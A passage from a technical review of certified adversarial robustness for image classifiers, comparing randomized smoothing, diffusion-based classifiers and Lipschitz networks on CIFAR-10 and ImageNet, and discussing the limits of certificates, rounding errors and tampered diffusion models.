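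All this repetition takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that DensePure needs 400 million network passes per CIFAR-10 image. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that denoising takes nearly all the time. For 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, even one-step denoising took 553 seconds, while a ResNet-50 classified the results in 11 seconds. DiffSmooth therefore denoises each copy once and repeats only the classification. It adds a smaller amount of noise to the denoised image several times, averages the classifier's confidence over these versions, and counts the top label as one vote. The classifiers it uses have already been trained on noisy images, and simply putting a diffusion model in front of them had brought little improvement.

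Zhang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 43.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, where the previous best was 39.4%. Some of their other headline figures are doubtful. They describe 59.2% at radius 0.5 as an improvement on 42.8%, but Carlini and colleagues had already reached 63.0% at that radius. For ImageNet, they report 48.2% at radius 1.0 and 53.0% at radius 1.5. Any image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

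### Comparing certified accuracy

The table compares the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of several methods that use a diffusion model and one that doesn't, Boosting, which smooths an ensemble of networks trained for the purpose. "Fine-tuned" means the ordinary classifier was trained further on denoised images. The extra data is ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Method | Diffusion model's task | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
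|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APNDC | classify | no | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| DensePure | denoise repeatedly | yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Vision transformer | denoise once | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | denoise once | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| WideResNet | denoise once | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| WideResNet, fine-tuned | denoise once | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
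| Boosting | none | no | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |

The fairest comparison for APNDC is with the fine-tuned WideResNet, since neither uses extra data. APNDC scores five to seven points higher at the three smaller radii. At radius 1.0 its lead is less than two points, which is within the sampling error for its 512 test images. Boosting does as well as APNDC at that radius without a diffusion model. APNDC also used only a tenth as many votes as most of the other methods, a disadvantage that is greatest at large radii.

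Chen and colleagues compared their classifier with results for diffusion-denoised smoothing that they took from the DensePure paper. These are lower than the results Carlini and colleagues reported themselves, for example 73.8% rather than 76.7% at radius 0.25. The 76.7% is as good as DensePure's result at that radius, so DensePure's advantage on CIFAR-10 is limited to the larger radii.

On ImageNet, the comparison depends on how good the ordinary classifier is. Chen and colleagues tested images reduced to 64 by 64, using small networks and no extra data. At radius 0.5, APNDC certified 38.3% of the images, diffusion-denoised smoothing 30.7% and DensePure 29.3%. With full-size images and a large classifier pretrained on extra data, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at the same radius, 14 points above the previous best. Nobody appears to have certified a noised diffusion classifier on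 full-size ImageNet images. When a strong pretrained classifier is available, there is currently little practical reason to use a diffusion model as the classifier.

### Classifiers that see imperfectly cleaned images

The table also shows that fine-tuning raised the WideResNet's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 26.1% to 36.4% with the same diffusion model. Before fine-tuning, the classifier had not been trained on denoised images, which differ from photographs in ways that hurt its accuracy.

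Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace this difference to errors in estimating the noise. If the added noise is $\sigma\epsilon$ and the network estimates it as $\sigma\hat\epsilon$, the denoised image is

$$\hat x=x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon).$$

The classifier receives the clean image plus the product of the estimation error and the noise level. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised images moved steadily further from the originals as the noise increased, in both ℓ2 distance and visual similarity. "Covariate shift" means that a model's inputs in use differ from those it was trained on.

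Their remedy is a form of adversarial training applied to the noise. They draw random noise and adjust it by gradient steps to make the classifier as likely as possible to misclassify the denoised image. They then train the classifier on the resulting images while keeping the diffusion model fixed. They report the best certified accuracies so far on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

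Noised diffusion classifiers avoid this problem because the network that classifies the noisy image was trained on noisy images. This may explain part of their lead when neither method uses extra data.

### A different noise level for each image

Smoothed classifiers are also limited by their single noise level, which must balance large radii against recognizable images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) found that the best level varies considerably from one CIFAR-10 image to the next. But letting the classifier choose a level for each image creates a gap in the proof, because an attacker might alter the image in a way that changes the chosen level.

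Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if the chosen noise level stays the same throughout the certified ball, and they use a second smoothed classifier to guarantee this. This classifier chooses the level by a vote over copies of the image with a fixed amount of noise. Its certificate gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which that choice can't change. The main classifier then takes a vote at the chosen noise level, which gives a radius $R_c$. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two stages share the permitted error rate. Sun and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

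Dual Randomized Smoothing clearly beats Multiscale, an earlier method that varies the noise, but its advantage over a fixed noise level is much less clear. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Sun and colleagues' tests, which all used diffusion-denoised smoothing and 10,000 votes. Accuracy at radius 0 is accuracy without an attack.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
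| Fixed at 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0.00 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 |
| Multiscale | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 |
| Dual | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 |

A fixed level of 0.5 beats the dual method in every column except the last, even though only the dual method's classifier was fine-tuned. On ImageNet, a fixed level of 0.5 is also ahead at every tested radius up to 1.5. The dual method is useful mainly when one classifier must provide certificates at both small and very large radii. It takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

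The theorem also allows a different classifier at each noise level, so the second network can choose the best classifier for each image. The proof would still hold if one of these were a noised diffusion classifier.

### Certificates built into the network

Randomized smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box and estimates its behavior by sampling. Another approach is to design a network with a known bound on its sensitivity. Suppose a network outputs one number, $f(x)$, positive for cat and negative for dog, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $K$. A perturbation of ℓ2 length $r$ can change the output by at most $Kr$, so the label can't change within a distance of $|f(x)|/K$. With $K=1$ and an output of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.6. With more classes, the same argument compares the winner with each rival and takes the smallest radius. A single pass through the network gives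 both the label and the certificate, and because there is no sampling, the certificate has no failure probability.

The plain diffusion classifier's Lipschitz certificate cannot certify a radius above 0.39, because it bounds the change in a probability and two probabilities cannot differ by more than one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average certified radius was only 0.156. Certificates based on a network's raw scores do not have this limit.

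It is hard to prove a small enough $K$. The usual bound multiplies the constants of all the layers, so small overestimates compound. If each of 32 layers has a true constant of 1 but is only proven to have a constant of at most 1.1, the bound for the whole network is about 21 instead of 1, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that preserve distances exactly or can only reduce them. Its weights are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. An ordinary training step would leave these matrices no longer orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead updates each one by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal matrix. At the end of every pass through the training data, it replaces each weight matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

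Most vision networks combine information from different parts of an image using convolutions, small filters that slide across it. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on one channel at a time, with the image wrapping round at its edges, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. So LipNeXt shifts some of its channels by one position. These operations take little enough computation for networks of up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

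The following are the best results for LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues measured mostly at the small radii customary for such networks.

| Dataset and training data | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---|
| CIFAR-10, no added data | 85.0 | 73.2 at 0.14, 58.8 at 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, with images from a diffusion model | 92.7 | 81.7 at 0.14, 55.8 at 0.42 |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0 | 41.2 at 0.14 |
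| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0 | 22.4 at 1.0 |

Larger networks did better, and on ImageNet at radius 1.0 LipNeXt improved on the previous best of its kind by eight points. Smoothed classifiers are still well ahead. APNDC certifies 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, more than LipNeXt certifies at the smaller radius of 0.42, even with generated images. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% with extra data. Extra data doesn't explain the whole gap, since Boosting had reached 44.6% without extra data or a diffusion model.

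### Are smoothing certificates too unreliable and too slow?

Hu and colleagues object to randomized smoothing for two reasons. Its certificates can be false, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical, even at an error rate below 0.1%. It also needs thousands of network passes per image, which has restricted most tests to 1,000 images or fewer.

The first objection is easier to answer, because the number of votes needed grows slowly as the permitted error rate falls. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that more votes can reduce the error rate, but say it would take far more of them. With unanimous votes, however, reducing the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the votes needed to certify the same radius. One can also keep 100,000 votes at a noise level of 0.25 and accept a maximum radius of 0.91 instead of 0.95. A small chance of error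 remains, so someone who needs certainty may still prefer a deterministic method.

Speed is a more serious problem. Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so certifying one image with 100,000 votes takes about two minutes on a fast graphics card. They still tested all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but LipNeXt needs only one pass per image.

Defenders of smoothing point to its accuracy on large problems. Sun and colleagues write that deterministic methods give exact guarantees but scale poorly to large models. LipNeXt weakens the argument about model size, because it trains stably with two billion parameters. But it still certifies only about half as many ImageNet images at radius 1.0 as the older smoothed ensemble. The noised diffusion classifier is only slightly more accurate than diffusion-denoised smoothing, and its certificates take far longer to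 compute.

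## What the certificates cover and what they leave open

The robust diffusion classifier kept 75.67% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, more than any other diffusion classifier, but it has no certificate. The useful certificates are for the noised diffusion classifiers, which nobody appears to have attacked. These certificates don't support the 75.67% figure, because they cover ℓ2 changes, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to very small ℓ∞ changes.

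### Which classifier has which guarantee

The table puts Chen and colleagues' attack results on CIFAR-10 beside their later certificates. The attack columns give the percentage of images labelled correctly.

| Classifier | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | Guarantee | Size of the guarantee |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 35.94 | 76.95 | ℓ2 radius from a Lipschitz bound | at most 0.39, average 0.156 or less |
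| Robust diffusion classifier | 75.67 | 82.03 | none published | none |
| Noised diffusion classifier (APNDC) | none published | none published | ℓ2 radius from randomized smoothing | 70.7% of images at radius 0.5 |

The average radius for the plain diffusion classifier depends heavily on how it weights the noise levels. Chen and colleagues got 0.0002 with the weights in the classifier's definition, 0.009 with equal weights, and 0.156 by ignoring all noise levels up to 0.5. Most image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a radius of 0.0002 is too small to cover changing one value by one step. The attacks were run on a version that uses all the noise levels, not the one with the 0.156 average. Chen and colleagues expect that ignoring the low levels makes the classifier easier to certify but may shorten its true safe distance, because the network then sees only the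 noisier copies.

The Lipschitz bound does not apply to the robust diffusion classifier. Likelihood maximization can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, more than four times the largest radius the bound can certify, so two nearly identical images could be far apart when they reach the diffusion classifier. Randomized smoothing could use the robust diffusion classifier as its base classifier, since the theorem accepts any base classifier. But the certificate would cover the majority vote over noisy copies, not the single run that Chen and colleagues attacked.

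Chen and colleagues prefer the plain diffusion classifier in practice, despite its smaller certificates, because it has access to nearly clean copies of the image. A noised classifier starts from an image that has already lost detail, which matters most for small images with many possible classes. The argument is plausible, but it concerns true robustness, and comparing certificates can't test it because a larger certificate doesn't imply a larger true safe distance. A test would require attacking both kinds of classifier under the same threat model. The plain classifier's 35.94% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack also counts against using it in practice.

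### What an ℓ2 radius covers in ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all $d$ pixel values by the full limit $\epsilon$ makes a change with an ℓ2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. An ℓ2 certificate of radius $R$ therefore covers every ℓ∞ change smaller than

$$r_\infty=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and its square root is about 55.4. The table applies this conversion to APNDC's certificates.

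| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ change covered | Images certified, % |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.30/255 | 70.7 |
| 0.75 | 3.45/255 | 54.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.60/255 | 38.2 |
| 1.74 | 8/255 | not reported |

APNDC has an ℓ∞ guarantee. If the attacker changes each value by no more than 2/255, it provably labels at least 70.7% of the test images correctly, apart from the small error rate that smoothing allows. The attacks on the robust diffusion classifier allowed changes four times as large.

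An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also covers some of the changes that the 8/255 threat model allows, such as changing up to 254 of the 3,072 values by the full amount. But most perturbations within the 8/255 limit have an ℓ2 length greater than 0.5. One drawn uniformly at random typically has a length of about 1.0, and a deliberate attack tends to change many values by the full 8/255.

In principle, smoothing can certify a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 votes, a noise level of 0.5 is too low, because even a unanimous vote certifies only 1.60. A noise level of 1.0 is enough if about 96% of the votes agree, but few images are still recognizable enough for that under so much noise. In Sun and colleagues' tests of diffusion-denoised smoothing, the best method certified only 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.75.

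The robust diffusion classifier's score may still be correct. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains many changes that the ℓ∞ attacker isn't allowed to make, so a classifier could resist every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 and still have a much smaller ℓ2 radius. A certified ℓ2 radius of at least 1.74 guarantees robustness to the ℓ∞ attacker, but a smaller one doesn't show whether the classifier is robust to that attacker.

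### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ changes

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 threat model because it treats all directions alike. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for large images, no other kind of noise can do much better than Gaussian noise under the ℓ∞ threat model.

Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all $d$ pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by $\epsilon$ raises the total by $d\epsilon$. Independent noise of level $\sigma$ on each value partly cancels out in the sum, so the total has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the attack moves the total by about 96, which is about seven times the noise's standard deviation of 14 and far too much for the noise to mask. This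 ratio grows with image size. Changing the shape of the noise makes little difference, because the sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian.

Suppose there are two labels and the winner gets a share $p$ of the votes. Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt d$. Kumar and colleagues show that no symmetric noise with a continuous distribution, drawn independently for each value with the same variance, can certify more than

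$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d(1-p)}}.$$

When the winner has 99% of the votes, this ceiling is about three times the Gaussian radius. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25, the Gaussian radius is 2.7/255 and the ceiling is 8.1/255. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out certifying 8/255 on images this small, but it doesn't provide a way to do it. Uniform noise has a much lower ceiling, 0.07/255 at the same noise level, even though it fills a box with the same shape as the ℓ∞ threat model.

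Another kind of noise could still help if it made images easier to recognize. Kumar and colleagues tested this by retraining a network on CIFAR-10 for several noise shapes. The share of votes for the right label depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* for any noise distribution, including those in which the noise on different pixels is related. For smoothing to guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of $\epsilon$ for every base classifier with a given gap between its top two scores, the variance of the noise on 99% of the pixel values must grow at least in proportion to $d\epsilon^2$. A full-size ImageNet image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the required standard deviation is seven times as high.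 Because pixel values have a fixed range, noise that keeps growing with image size eventually hides the picture.

Larger images may tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with CIFAR-10 images at three resolutions from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32. At a low noise level, the certified ℓ∞ radius grew with resolution. But larger images are usually used for harder tasks, and between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the ℓ∞ radius fell nearly as fast as the formula predicts.

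Neither proof covers every method. Kumar and colleagues' limits apply only to certificates calculated from the vote shares of the top two labels. A proof that also used the smoothness of the diffusion classifier could give a stronger certificate, but Chen and colleagues found no formula for the gain. Kumar and colleagues recommended noise that depends on the input, but *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that later research found such methods also get worse as images get larger. That paper proposes smoothing in a lower-dimensional space, which leaves out features that carry little information about the data but are useful to an attacker.

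Interval bound propagation does not use noise. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack and calculates the resulting range at every layer of the network. This suits ℓ∞ limits well, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it as infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data because of the time and memory it takes. A diffusion classifier would be an especially hard case because it runs a large network once for every class and noise level.

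### Comparing attacks and certificates at ℓ2 size 0.5

At an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the attack results and the certificates concern the same changes to the input. The noised diffusion classifier has 70.7% certified accuracy, while the plain and robust diffusion classifiers kept 76.95% and 82.03% accuracy under attack. Because these figures come from different classifiers, they don't show that the true robustness of diffusion classifiers lies between 71% and 82%.

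But each figure bounds only the accuracy of its own classifier. If a new attack reduced the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy to 20%, every certificate for the noised classifier would still be valid.

The plain diffusion classifier's bound can't certify any image at radius 0.5, so the share of images on which it is robust could be anywhere from zero to 76.95%. For the robust diffusion classifier, the range is zero to 82.03%. For APNDC, the share is at least 70.7% and at most 91.2%, which is its accuracy without an attack. Each of these figures comes from 512 images, so sampling error widens the ranges by a few points.

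An attack could narrow APNDC's range, and it would need to test only the images that APNDC labels correctly but can't certify, about 105 of the 512. With 100 attack steps, 128 noisy copies per step, ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, the attack would take about 128 million forward passes per image, plus backward passes for the gradients. The certificate takes fewer, about 100 million forward passes per image, but is computed for far more images.

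### A certified label can be wrong

A certificate proves that nearby images get the same label, not that the label is right. Researchers can exclude wrong labels from certified accuracy because they know the right answers for their test images. Those answers aren't available when a classifier is in use, so it may certify an ordinary mistake. As an extreme example, Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives every image the same label with a score of 0.75. With noise of 0.25, this useless classifier would certify every image at radius 0.17.

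An image altered by a successful attack can also receive a certificate. Suppose an image of a cat has a certified radius of 0.5 and an attacker changes it by 1.5. The new image may lie well inside the region that the classifier labels "dog" and have a certified radius of its own. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether somebody has tampered with an image. Adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary between classes, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing.

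A certificate is more informative if the defender can assume a limit on the attacker. Suppose an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.6, and no attacker can have changed it by more than 0.5. The original image must then lie inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the attack didn't cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against such an attacker, but object that real attackers need not keep to the limit.

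They also warn that certificates can help attackers narrow their search by showing where no adversarial example exists, and recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This precaution does little against white-box attackers, who can calculate the certified radii themselves.

### Changes outside the certified ball

Many changes that look slight have a large ℓ2 length. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 3/255 is hardly noticeable, but the change has length 0.65 and lies outside a radius of 0.5. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1, for a length of 1.73. Small shifts, rotations and StAdv's distortions can also fall outside that radius, so the plain diffusion classifier's high accuracy under StAdv is not certified.

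The obvious remedy is to prove a certificate for the changes that matter in the application. Cullen and colleagues point to certificates for other norms and, for sequence classifiers, certificates based on the number of edits. They also suggest combining several certificates to cover more kinds of change, though each one adds computation. They would like researchers to seek wider coverage as well as larger radii in a single norm.

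### Rounding errors

The theorems behind certificates use real numbers, but computers round their results to a limited number of digits. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents attacks that exploit this difference. For a linear classifier with two labels and output $w\cdot x+b$, the exact distance from an image to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

This is also the largest radius anyone can validly certify. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, an adversarial example may exist just inside it. The paper describes a systematic search that found such examples for linear models with exact certificates and for a neural network whose radius came from a verifier, a program that proves properties of trained networks.

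Rounding can also make a perturbation look short enough to lie inside the certified radius when it isn't. The paper therefore ran a stricter test that counted only perturbations whose true length was within the radius. The attacks succeeded less often in this test, but some still succeeded, which a valid certificate should rule out.

The paper's remedy is rounded interval arithmetic. The program calculates a lower and an upper limit for each result instead of a single rounded number, and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The true radius then lies between the two limits, so the program can safely certify the lower one.

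Randomized smoothing also depends on exact arithmetic. Its theorem assumes that the noise is perfectly Gaussian and is added to the image exactly, but a computer only approximates both. The radius certified by smoothing is usually conservative for a real network, so rounding is less likely to expose an adversarial example than with an exact certificate. A strict guarantee would still require a proof that accounts for rounding. A machine-checked proof such as Sun and colleagues' verifies the theorem but not the arithmetic of the program that applies it.

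Cullen and colleagues recommend open, shared code that outsiders can audit, following the example of OpenDP, a software project whose developers check both code and proofs. OpenDP is for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Research on implementing differential privacy had found rounding problems that earlier theoretical work overlooked.

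### A tampered diffusion model

Anyone who builds a defence on a downloaded diffusion model also has to trust it. *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIFF2, an attack that alters the diffusion model before the defender uses it. The altered model works normally on clean images, but when an image contains a trigger pattern chosen by the attacker, the model steers its denoising towards a set of images the attacker has also chosen. In tests on several datasets, DIFF2 significantly reduced both accuracy after purification and certified accuracy.

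The smoothing theorem also holds for a tampered base classifier, so DIFF2 does not contradict it. If a defender certifies a clean image at radius 0.5 using the tampered model, no trigger with an ℓ2 length below 0.5 can change the smoothed classifier's label, but a longer one can. Certificates calculated for the original model do not cover the tampered one. Testing the tampered model on clean images may not reveal the problem, because it behaves normally on them.

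This risk is relevant to diffusion classifiers because Chen and colleagues present using a single off-the-shelf diffusion model as one of their method's strengths. How well DIFF2 would work against a diffusion classifier is uncertain. The attack redirects the process by which the model generates an image, whereas a diffusion classifier compares reconstruction errors under different labels, so an attacker might have to design the tampering to target those errors.

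Li and colleagues explored countermeasures, which they describe as directions for future research. In the meantime, a defender can check that the downloaded file matches the publisher's copy. This detects tampering after publication but not a dishonest publisher. A defender who trains the model themselves doesn't need to trust a publisher, but this costs much more, and someone could still tamper with the training data.

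### Do certificates make systems safer?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They don't dispute the theorems, but they worry that words such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" lead people to expect protection against adversarial examples in general. A company that believes its classifier has this protection may see no need for other security measures.

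They also think that research papers give users too little information to choose a method. A radius of 2, for example, means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart the images in their own collection are. Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to other data. Papers rarely compare the time and memory that different kinds of certificate require, although users need this information to decide whether a method is practical. An annual competition compares verifiers on common software and hardware, but it leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

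*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) made the opposite case two years earlier. It treats resistance to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. On this view, a certificate can be worth having even if it doesn't cover every attack, because a classifier that fails against tiny changes is unfit for them. The paper also argues that certification ends the cycle of new attacks breaking defences and new defences replacing them, and it questions the common belief that certified robustness must reduce accuracy.

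The history of diffusion-based defences supports the argument about cat-and-mouse games. Likelihood maximization with an ordinary network lost most of its reported accuracy to a later attack. Better attacks can't lower APNDC's 70.7%, provided that the arithmetic and the model are sound. The minimum-requirement argument is also reasonable, but it gives certificates a modest role, because there may be many other reasons to reject a classifier that passes the test at radius 0.5.

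Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree that a certificate can improve security, but they think false confidence is likely to undo the benefit. They don't establish how often this happens, which is an empirical question. The user studies they cite are about privacy guarantees, not certified classifiers.

The title of Chen and colleagues' paper calls diffusion models "certifiably robust classifiers". A reader who overlooks the norm and radii given in the abstract could assume the certificates guarantee more than they do.
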